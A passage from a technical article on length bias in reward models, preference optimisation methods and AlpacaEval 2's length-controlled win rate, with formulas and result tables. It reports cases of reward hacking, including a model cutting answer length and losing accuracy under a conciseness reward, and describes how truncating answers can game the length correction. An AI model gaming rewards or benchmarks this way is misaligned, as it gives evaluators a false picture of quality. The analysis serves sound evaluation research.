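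The correction removes the part of an attribute's score that rises with verbosity on the reference data, including what longer answers earned by containing more. If E was the most helpful answer, its corrected score is wrong. The value of $\lambda$ is also specific to the reference data. If helpfulness rises by only 0.2 per point of verbosity on a trained policy's answers, subtracting 0.5 per point leaves a slope of −0.3, and the reward favours terser answers. If helpfulness rises by 0.8, a slope of +0.3 remains.

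Even if every attribute has zero correlation with length, the final reward may still correlate with it. Zero Pearson correlations would carry over to a sum with fixed weights, because covariances add. Rank correlations don't add in this way, and the gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt. The gate learned those weights from better/worse labels with a Bradley-Terry loss. If longer answers tended to be labelled better on some kind of prompt, the gate could learn to give more weight to the attributes that still rise with length there. Wang and colleagues also fitted the attributes on top of a frozen scalar Bradley-Terry reward model. ArmoRM is a multi-objective reward, but scalar preference labels shaped both its features and its final weights.

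ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. This gap reflects the attributes, the gate and the verbosity correction together, so it doesn't isolate the correction's effect.

In an outside test, Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, to compare ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model. On pairs that differed in length, the standardised effect of the longer version on the reward was −0.02 for ArmoRM and −1.13 for Skywork. Nadaf also extracted a direction in each network's activations that corresponds to verbosity. Its cosine similarity with the direction that raises the reward was −0.05 for ArmoRM and 0.32 for Skywork.

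Both results suggest ArmoRM is close to neutral, but neither is strong evidence. The length test used only three pairs. The two tests also conflict on Skywork, which appears to penalise length on one and reward verbosity on the other. For ArmoRM, the second test used an unweighted average of the 19 attribute directions instead of the gated reward, so it may not have captured the correction.

### Length as an objective of its own

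A developer can also leave the quality signal alone and put length beside it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with a method called iLR-DPO. In each round the current policy writes two answers per prompt, a reward model labels the better one, and the policy trains on the pairs with this loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, p + \alpha\,\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\Big), \qquad p = \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}$$

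Here $|y|$ is length in tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.02, and the reference model is the policy from the end of the previous round. The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign, because a longer chosen answer makes the bracket larger, which leaves the policy less to learn from that pair. At the start of a round $p$ is zero. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the bracket equals 2 and the pair's gradient has a weight of $1 - \sigma(2) = 0.12$. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88, so the pair counts about seven times as much. The best policy under this loss maximises the original reward minus 0.02 per token, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

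Liu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model, openchat-3.5-0106, and ran three rounds. AlpacaEval 2 reports answer length in characters.

| Model | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 |
| iLR-DPO, round 1 (no penalty yet) | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
| iLR-DPO, round 2 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 1,938 |
| iLR-DPO, round 3 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |
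| Iterative DPO without the penalty, round 3 | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |

The last two rows are close to a controlled experiment, since both runs used the same reward model, prompts and $\beta$. Dropping the penalty nearly tripled the length, raised the raw win rate by 7.3 points and lowered the length-controlled (LC) win rate by 5 points. The penalised model also scored higher on MT-Bench (7.02 against 6.41) and Arena-Hard (20.7% against 18.1%), although one round of ordinary DPO beat both on Arena-Hard (22.1%). The penalised model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 65.8% after round 3. There is no matching figure for the unpenalised run, so it is unclear whether the penalty caused the drop.

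The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark influenced the length term. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of the first round because the top models' responses on the benchmark were about 2,000 characters long and their own were shorter. Their final average was within four characters of the baseline's 2,049, and at equal length the raw and length-controlled win rates are almost the same.

Liu and colleagues describe this as multi-objective training, and it is in the sense that preference and length are separate terms. But the preference labels came from Starling-RM-34B, which gives one overall score, so the result is good evidence for penalising length and no evidence for splitting quality into attributes. The reward model still tended to pick longer answers, because the length penalty was only in the training loss. When it chose the best of 64 answers from the final policy, the average length rose from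 2,045 to 2,340 characters. Liu and colleagues also point out that length differs from verbosity, and suggest replacing the token count with a reward model for verbosity.

Later work often makes brevity a separate reward or one item in a checklist of requirements. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three rewards between 0 and 1: correctness, reasoning quality scored by a language-model judge, and a conciseness score computed from length. One of their comparison methods, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds them with fixed weights.

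| Training | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 16,300 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 0.559 | 6,200 |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 times | 0.700 | 13,300 |

With equal weights, the model cut its answers by more than half and lost 15 points of accuracy, which Jang and colleagues consider consistent with reward hacking driven by length. One likely mechanism involves prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong. The answers all get the same correctness score, which normalises to zero, so only the other two rewards can separate them. If the reasoning is equally poor in every answer, training favours the shortest one. Multiplying the normalised correctness score by 25 leaves it at zero on these prompts, but makes correctness dominate on prompts with both right and wrong answers.

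Another run dealt with the problem more directly by using a gate, which gave incorrect answers no reward for reasoning quality or conciseness. Accuracy rose to about 0.73, but conciseness improved only about half as much as it did in a model specialised for brevity. Jang and colleagues' own method puts the objectives in a strict order. Each sampled answer trains the model towards the specialist for the most important objective it has not met, so conciseness matters only once correctness and reasoning quality are satisfactory. This method reached an accuracy of 0.745 with a similar gain in conciseness. These are mostly single runs on a proprietary model, and the gate depends on answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Chat comparisons have no equally reliable check, so the weight on conciseness matters more there.

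### When no attribute measures length

UltraFeedback, a common source of "multi-objective" training data, has no length term. Each answer has ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as well as an overall score. Developers build preference pairs from either the overall score or the average of the four ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors in individual ratings, but not of an error that all four share.

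Let each of $k$ attributes measure the same quality $q$ with the same length slope $b$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Their average is

$$\bar a = q + b\,\ell + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \varepsilon_i$$

The noise variance falls to $\sigma^2/k$ and the slope stays at $b$. The share of the error variance that comes from length is therefore

$$\frac{b^2\,\text{Var}(\ell)}{b^2\,\text{Var}(\ell) + \sigma^2/k}$$

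If length contributes a variance of 1 to a single attribute's error and noise contributes 4, length accounts for 20% of the error variance. Averaging four attributes reduces the noise variance to 1, so length accounts for 50%. With sixteen attributes, length would account for 80%.

Averaging still cuts the reward's total error variance from 5 to 2, so the reward will rank answers more accurately and score better on a benchmark of preference pairs. But a policy can learn the length slope because it is consistent, unlike random noise. If quality itself has a variance of 2, averaging raises the reward's correlation with quality from 0.53 to 0.71 and its correlation with length from 0.38 to 0.50. Both correlations grow by the same factor, so the average doesn't favour length more strongly relative to quality, but the same amount of selection now increases both quality and length more. The argument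 also applies to methods such as SMORM that average a scalar output with attribute outputs.

Real attributes depart from these assumptions. One language model usually rates all four aspects, so a misjudgment of one probably affects the others. If the noise terms correlate at 0.5, averaging leaves a noise variance of 2.5 and length's share rises only to 29%. The slopes will also differ, and truthfulness might even fall with length, because an answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. Averaging the attributes then leaves their average slope, which is zero only by chance. Adding a fifth attribute for conciseness with a slope of $-b$ and an equal weight would not remove the length term either, since the summed slope would drop only from $4b$ to $3b$. Conciseness would need four times the weight of each other attribute. In the maths experiment, however, an equal weight was already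 far too much. The right weight depends on the slopes, which the number of attributes does not determine.

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that a helpfulness reward can increase with response length. Fu and colleagues used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for both attributes. For each prompt, they kept a pool of four answers, showed a language model the two highest-scoring or the two lowest-scoring as examples, asked it for new answers, and again kept the extremes. The longest answers in the pool got longer with each round, and the rank correlation between helpfulness reward and length rose sharply. They stopped after three rounds because they saw a risk of reward hacking.

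In one example, a user asks how to invest in a 401(k), an American retirement plan. The top answer grew from about 60 words to about 250 while its helpfulness reward rose from 3.44 to 6.54. Some of that increase was deserved, because the first answer wrongly told the user to open an account with a brokerage, while the last one explained how to enrol through an employer and gave the annual contribution limit. The added text also included general encouragement and a closing paragraph with no new information. The experiment can't show how much of the reward increase came from better advice and how much from padding, but it does show that selecting on this reward also selects for length.

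In the method's next step, Fu and colleagues gave a language model the best and worst answers and asked it to write an instruction that would encourage the better kind. For helpfulness, the instruction was to give detailed explanations, suggest additional resources and answer questions the user had not yet asked. The opposite instruction, which covered all the attributes at once, began with a direction to avoid elaboration. Reading these instructions is an easy way to check for a length term, and an attribute needs closer examination if its plain-language description consists largely of requests to write more.

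The weights on two reward attributes can also control length, even if neither attribute mentions length. On answers from a small model, Phi-2, helpfulness and harmlessness rewards correlated at −0.51. In one example, Fu and colleagues asked a model how to hurt someone with an ice pick. It replied "Hi there." when harmlessness had a weight of 0.9 and wrote a full paragraph when helpfulness had that weight. A developer who tunes these weights for safety may unintentionally change the average response length on sensitive prompts.

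### Tracing the slope to its source

An attribute's name is a poor guide to how its reward varies with length. Jang and colleagues trained a specialist model for each of several rewards from the same starting point. The specialist for judge-rated efficiency was more concise than the one trained on the explicit length-based reward, with conciseness scores of 0.840 and 0.813. The efficiency specialist's accuracy fell to about 0.63. The specialist for verification, which rewards checking one's work, became less concise than the starting model. A reward that combined efficiency and verification would therefore contain two length terms with opposite signs, even though neither attribute is called length.

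Finding the slope therefore takes measurement. The method extends the within-prompt audit of a scalar reward to every attribute:

1. Take the weights from the code that trains the policy. As HelpSteer2 shows, the weights behind a published benchmark score may be different.
2. Take the same sample of answers as for a scalar reward, score every attribute, and regress each one on length within each prompt. The average coefficient is an estimate of $b_i$.
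3. Multiply each coefficient by its weight and add the products. If a gate sets the weights, do this prompt by prompt before averaging.
4. Look for length terms outside the reward, such as a margin in the loss, a requested verbosity level or a rule for selecting answers.
5. Repeat the measurement on answers from the trained policy, because a correction fitted to one set of answers may not hold for another.

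As with a scalar reward, a positive slope may reflect useful content, so the attribute still needs to be tested on short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The sum can also be misleading when slopes differ between kinds of prompt. A reward that favours long essays and short factual answers may have an average slope near zero but still change the length of almost every answer.

DPO allows an even simpler check. The reward affects the policy only through the pairs it creates, so the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, in tokens, summarises the length signal in training. Rebuilding the pairs from the same sampled answers with a different verbosity weight takes almost no compute and shows how many choices change. If moving the weight from 0 to −0.4 changes a large share of the pairs, the choice of weight is a substantial part of what the multi-objective arm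 tests.

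## How the length-controlled win rate works and how it reorders methods

AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled (LC) win rate is meant to correct for the judge's length bias and is applied after judging. It uses a regression with length as one predictor of the verdicts to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as a logistic function of three terms:

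$$q(z_m, z_b, x) = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

The model term is the advantage of model $m$ over the baseline $b$ that length and instruction don't explain. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference over the instructions, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how closely the verdicts on this model follow length. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients measure how much that difficulty matters for each model. The instruction term explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise. It doesn't remove a bias, because the choice of model doesn't affect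 how difficult an instruction is for the baseline.

The tanh function makes each extra character count for less as an answer gets longer than the baseline's. If $s$ is 900 characters, the length feature is 0.46 for an answer 450 characters longer than the baseline's, 0.76 for one 900 characters longer, and 0.96 for one 1,800 characters longer. The feature never reaches 1, so length can't add more than $\phi$ to the log-odds. Similarly, the human annotators of MultiPref had a preference for the longer answer that stopped growing once that answer was about twice as long as the other.

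Setting the two lengths equal makes the length term zero, because $\tanh(0) = 0$. The average of what is left is the LC win rate:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Like the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and the scores before and after swapping model and baseline add up to 100%. This is because every term is zero in the first case and changes sign in the second. Cruder corrections don't have these properties. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the tested model's, so a model that wins 60% of comparisons with answers half as long as GPT-4's would score 120%.

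### Fitting the coefficients

The baseline is the same for every model on the leaderboard, so its coefficients can be absorbed into those of the tested models. That leaves three parameters per model and one per instruction. With 128 models and 805 instructions, there are 1,189 parameters to estimate from about 103,000 verdicts.

Dubois and colleagues fit the parameters in two stages. They first run one regression on all the models, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1, and keep only the instruction difficulties $\gamma_x$. They then fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, reusing those difficulties. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of the models already on the leaderboard. Each model also has its own length coefficient, so the correction can be strong for one model in a comparison and weak for the other.

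The fit uses five-fold cross-validation and an $L_2$ penalty to avoid overfitting, plus a weak penalty on $\phi$ to limit gaming. A developer could raise the score by truncating every answer that is worse than the baseline's to a few characters. Those answers would lose, but the regression would attribute the losses to length, and setting the length term to zero would erase them. With the penalty on $\phi$, the regression attributes poor results to the model first and uses length only for what remains. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers in this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, and the LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on $\phi$ and 12.2% with it. The penalty reduces the exploit but doesn't remove it, and it had no noticeable effect on models whose answers hadn't been manipulated to raise the score.

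### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The example omits the instruction term and assumes the same length contribution for every answer in an arm, so each win rate is a single logistic function.

| | Scalar arm | Multi-objective arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.85 | −0.70 |
| Length contribution | +0.40 | 0 |
| Sum (log-odds) | −0.45 | −0.70 |
| Raw win rate | 38.9% | 33.2% |
| LC win rate | 29.9% | 33.2% |

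The scalar arm leads by 5.7 points on the raw win rate and trails by 3.3 points on the LC win rate. A length contribution of 0.40 is not extreme, since it could come from a $\phi$ of 0.60 and answers 0.8 standard deviations longer than the baseline's.

A much smaller length contribution would also have put the scalar arm ahead on the raw win rate, as long as it exceeded the 0.15 gap between the two model terms. With a $\phi$ of 0.60 and the standard deviation of 900 characters used earlier, about 230 extra characters, or two or three sentences, are enough.

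The regression can also predict how the two arms would do against each other, because the baseline's coefficients cancel. At equal length, the scalar arm would win $\sigma(-0.85 + 0.70)$, or 46.3%, of comparisons. This assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent from one pair of models to another, so a direct comparison is still worth running.

### How well the correction works

In their verbosity test, Dubois and colleagues prompted six models for concise, standard and detailed answers. A measure of quality shouldn't change much between the prompts.

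| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, LC | Standard, raw | Standard, LC | Detailed, raw | Detailed, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
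| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

For the baseline model, the range shrinks from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappears. Across the six models, the spread relative to the average win rate falls from 25% to 10%. The other models show less improvement. GPT-4's range drops only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's grows slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2.

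Part of the reason is that the correction raises these models' win rates, and the same change in log-odds moves a win rate by more percentage points near 30% than near 10%. Measured in log-odds, GPT-4's range shrinks by about 40% and GPT-3.5's by a third. Some of the remaining range may also reflect real differences in quality, but a prompt about verbosity can still move a length-controlled win rate by 12 points.

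The correction also reorders models that had no instruction about length. Mixtral leads GPT-4 by 2.5 points on the raw win rate but trails it by 6.5 points on the length-controlled win rate.

The second test compares the benchmark with human votes. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models from these votes. Over the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. These correlations correspond to typical differences from the Arena ranking of about 3.8 and 2.2 places.

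The bootstrap p-value for this improvement is 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence is also indirect. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena users may favour longer answers themselves, so agreement with users' votes doesn't prove that the length effect has gone. The 38 models also range from weak to very strong. A benchmark can rank such a group almost perfectly and still get the order wrong for two models trained from the same starting point, which is what matters when comparing training signals.

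Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections that other users of the benchmark had proposed. The first averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. It becomes unstable when either group is small, as happens when a model's answers are nearly always longer. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Their correlations with the Arena were 0.95 and 0.96, and both left a relative spread of 15% across the three prompts. The regression did better on both measures, though not by a wide margin.

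### What happened to the leaderboard

The table below shows some of the changes on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard of 19 March 2024.

| System | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
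| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | 1,469 | 21.8% | 27.6% | −1 |
| guanaco-13b | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Three of the systems that lost eight places were built with PairRM, a small model that compares candidate answers and can supply preference labels. The Snorkel system led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 19 points before the correction and trailed it by 0.2 points afterwards.

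Length control generally raised proprietary models with short answers, and the biggest losses were among open models that had been through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. This need not have been deliberate, since the DPO runs on MultiPref also lengthened answers even though there was no benchmark to exploit.

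Changes in win rate are easier to interpret than changes in rank, which don't reliably show how much the correction affected a model. Samba-CoE-v0.2 gained 5.8 points but dropped a place because its neighbours gained more. Scores at the bottom of the table are so close together that Guanaco-13b dropped twelve places after losing half a point.

### Reorderings among training methods

Leaderboard systems differ in size, data and much else. To see what length control does to a comparison of training methods, it helps to have models that share a starting point and a set of preference pairs. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, provide several such comparisons. Their method is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

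$$r_{SimPO}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps the reward from changing just because an answer has more tokens. SimPO also requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. These comparisons show how much a ranking can depend on length when the training data is the same, but they don't test splitting quality into attributes, because all the methods train on a scalar signal.

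In one setting, Meng and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used PairRM to pick the best and worst. They trained nine models on the resulting data, tuning each method's settings separately.

| Method | Raw win rate | Raw rank | LC win rate | LC rank | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 34.8% | 1 | 32.1% | 1 | 2,193 |
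| CPO | 28.8% | 2 | 23.8% | 8 | 3,245 |
| DPO | 24.9% | 3= | 26.8% | 3 | 1,808 |
| ORPO | 24.9% | 3= | 24.5% | 5= | 2,022 |
| RRHF | 24.8% | 5 | 25.3% | 4 | 1,927 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.6% | 6 | 24.1% | 7 | 2,088 |
| R-DPO | 24.5% | 7 | 27.3% | 2 | 1,784 |
| KTO | 23.6% | 8 | 24.5% | 5= | 1,901 |
| IPO | 20.3% | 9 | 20.3% | 9 | 2,024 |
| Starting model | 14.7% | 10 | 17.1% | 10 | 1,676 |

With length control, CPO falls from second place to eighth, and from 3.9 points ahead of DPO to 3.0 points behind it. Like SimPO, CPO has no reference model, but it sums the log-probabilities over all tokens instead of averaging them, and it adds a term for imitating the chosen answers. On Arena-Hard, which had no length correction in this evaluation, CPO came first with 22.6%, ahead of SimPO with 21.0%, and its answers were again about 50% longer than SimPO's.

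Six methods in the middle of the table have raw win rates between 23.6% and 24.9%, each with a reported standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the raw results can't separate them. Their LC ranking runs from the shortest answers to the longest, with only KTO out of place. The correction should work this way, since a model that does equally well with shorter answers has the better model term. But this means that the order of these six depends almost entirely on the length adjustment, and a small error in the adjustment could change it. R-DPO, the length-penalised form of DPO that Park and colleagues proposed, rises most, from seventh to second.

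SimPO always ranks above DPO, but the size of its lead changes. In the table, "Base" means that Meng and colleagues did the supervised fine-tuning themselves, and "Instruct" means they started from a publicly released chat model.

| Setting | SimPO's lead, raw (points) | SimPO's lead, LC (points) | DPO length (characters) | SimPO length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 8.3 | 6.4 | 1,477 | 1,868 |
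| Mistral-7B Instruct | 9.9 | 5.3 | 1,808 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1,585 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1,883 | 1,825 |

Length control reduces SimPO's lead over DPO in the three settings where SimPO's answers are longer and increases it in the one where they are shorter. On Mistral-7B Instruct, nearly half of the raw lead disappears. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama data with ArmoRM, however, the two methods tied at 47.5% on the raw win rate, and SimPO led by 5.5 points after length control.

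Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its LC win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But in their own results for Mistral-7B Instruct, the LC win rate is 2.7 points lower. The test is also weak, because it depends on how long the model's answers are relative to the baseline's 2,049 characters rather than the starting model's answers. On Mistral-7B Base, SimPO training doubled the average length from 914 to 1,868 characters, and the LC win rate was still higher than the raw one. Comparing the length of the answers before and after training would show whether training lengthened them.

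The SimPO paper's ablation is better evidence. Without the division by length, SimPO on Mistral-7B Base produced answers of 2,345 characters, and its raw win rate fell from 20.8% to 13.2%. The extra text was often repetitive, so the judge evidently doesn't reward all extra length.

### Do the reorderings repeat?

CPO also falls in *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which compares seven methods for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. After one epoch, CPO had the longest answers, at 2,155 characters, and dropped from fourth on the raw win rate to sixth on the LC win rate, while KTO rose from sixth to fourth. When Llama-3-70B was the judge instead, CPO had the highest raw win rate of the seven, 54.8%, but only the fifth-highest LC win rate.

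After three epochs, SimPO led DPO with the GPT-4 judge by 0.6 points on the raw win rate and by 4.8 points on the LC win rate. DPO's answers averaged 2,284 characters and SimPO's 1,843. With the Llama judge, DPO led by 1.7 points on the raw win rate but trailed by 0.8 points on the LC win rate, a gap too small to establish which method is better.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) shows the most complete reversal. It used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model to compare DPO and SimPO with AlphaDPO, which adapts the required margin to each pair.

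| Method | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |
| AlphaDPO | 65.3% | 74.9% | 1,682 |

With length control, DPO goes from leading AlphaDPO by 5 points to trailing it by 8, although their answers differ by only 218 characters on average. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sun found a partial reversal, in which SimPO overtook DPO but AlphaDPO stayed last.

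DPO's answers on Gemma were slightly shorter than the baseline's on average, yet the correction lowered its win rate by 3.5 points. Average lengths can't explain this, because the regression uses the length difference on each instruction. A few very short answers can pull the average down while most answers are longer than the baseline's. The regression also fits a separate $\phi$ for each model. Without the coefficients, it's hard to know how much of the 13-point swing comes from the lengths and how much from differences in the fitted $\phi$.

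The correction also does not simply favour the shortest answers. Sun's method, DPOP, adds a penalty on the reference model's typical answer when the policy still ranks a pair wrongly. On Gemma, it had the longest answers of the four methods, at 1,970 characters, and the highest raw and LC win rates (73.8% and 78.2%).

Sometimes the length correction doesn't change the order. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tests length-normalised DPO with and without an extra regularisation term. The version with the term had higher raw and LC win rates on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. The correction raised both versions' scores on Mistral and lowered both on Llama and OLMo. The likely reason is that both versions divide by length in the same way, so they probably write answers of similar length and the correction changes their scores in similar ways.

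Besides reordering methods, length control can show that an apparent improvement is a decline. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most of the training methods raised the starting model's raw win rate, but many of them lowered its LC win rate. The best method on both measures, APO-hinge-zero, had a raw win rate of about 36% and an LC win rate of about 17%. These percentages aren't comparable with the others here because the study's baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

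### A change of labels that changed the length

The comparisons so far varied the loss and kept the preference labels fixed. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept the loss fixed and varied the labels. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models. In one arm, the answer from the larger Qwen model (3 billion parameters) was always labelled better, while in the other, GPT-4o judged the same pairs. Both signals are scalar, and they agreed on 80.5% of the pairs.

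The two models averaged about the same over eleven benchmarks, 63.4 with the size-based labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. But on AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on the size-based labels scored 36.1%, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels scored noticeably lower, although its answers were about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues think the length correction is the likely cause: GPT-4o probably favoured longer answers when it labelled the pairs, the model learned this preference in training, and the benchmark then penalised the extra length.

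The first half of this explanation fits the data. The size-based labels favoured shorter answers, with chosen answers averaging 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. GPT-4o could have weakened or reversed that tendency in the one-fifth of pairs where it disagreed with those labels.

The second half is incomplete, because the LC win rate doesn't directly deduct points for length. If GPT-4o's labels had only made the answers longer, the judge's bias would have raised the raw win rate and the correction would have brought it back to the level of the other arm. To end up lower, either the answers must have been worse at equal length or the regression must have removed too much. The raw win rates would help distinguish these cases. If the GPT-4o arm was also behind on raw win rate, despite its longer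 answers, the answers themselves were probably the problem. If it was ahead, the low score depends on the size of the correction.

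## When the length correction itself misleads

The LC win rate depends on a fitted coefficient for length. Sometimes the judge's verdicts aren't enough to determine that coefficient, or the fit attributes an effect of quality to length. Anyone with the answers, their lengths and the verdicts can check for signs of most of these failures.

### One arm is almost always longer

To estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length, the regression needs some of the model's answers to be near that length, a requirement known in causal inference as positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it.

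Suppose every answer from one arm is between 1,300 and 2,500 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 400. The length feature is then nearly constant, between 0.997 and 1 on every instruction, so the regression can estimate the sum of the model term and the length coefficient but not each separately. If the raw win rate is 40%, the sum is −0.41. A model term of −0.41 with a length coefficient of 0 gives an LC win rate of 40%. A model term of −1.01 with a coefficient of 0.60 fits the verdicts just as well but gives 27%. The penalties in the fit determine how the sum is split, and therefore the LC win rate. Data from other models doesn't help separate the terms, because each model has its own length coefficient.

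D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the length correction was misleading in one of their runs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four preference datasets with five objectives and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on MixEval-Hard, whose questions have known answers. Plain fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20 runs, but raised the MixEval-Hard score by at most 2.5. The run with the best MixEval-Hard score gained 7.7 points on that benchmark but only 5.1 on the LC win rate.

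The suspect model's answers were on average 1,883 characters longer than the starting model's. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports an average of 303 words per answer for the starting model and 324 for the AlpacaEval baseline, so the trained model probably wrote almost twice as much as the baseline. Still, this is only a suspicion, and the high LC win rate looks less odd given that the same run gained 5.1 points on a later version of MixEval-Hard, not far below the best run's 6.0.

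In a cleaner illustration, Hu, Song and colleagues (*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, 2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, which also supplies the baseline, to answer the AlpacaEval instructions within set word ranges. The baseline answers average 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
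| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Between the last two rows the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the LC win rate by 18. Hu and colleagues think that excessive length makes answers less consistent, so some of the fall may be real. But few baseline answers can be as long as 900 words, so the regression extrapolates, and an unstable estimate would be expected to change suddenly. The direction of the error is hard to predict. AlpacaEval's penalty on the length coefficient should leave a wordy model with too much credit, yet here the correction subtracted 31 points.

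The check is to count how often each arm's answer is shorter than the baseline's. There is no published threshold, but if the share is below about a tenth, the LC win rate deserves little trust. Refitting with a stronger and a weaker penalty also helps, because a score that moves by several points depends more on the penalty than on the verdicts. Prompting the model for shorter or longer answers, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest, restores the overlap in length, though a request for brevity can also change what an answer says.

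### Scores that move with the requested length

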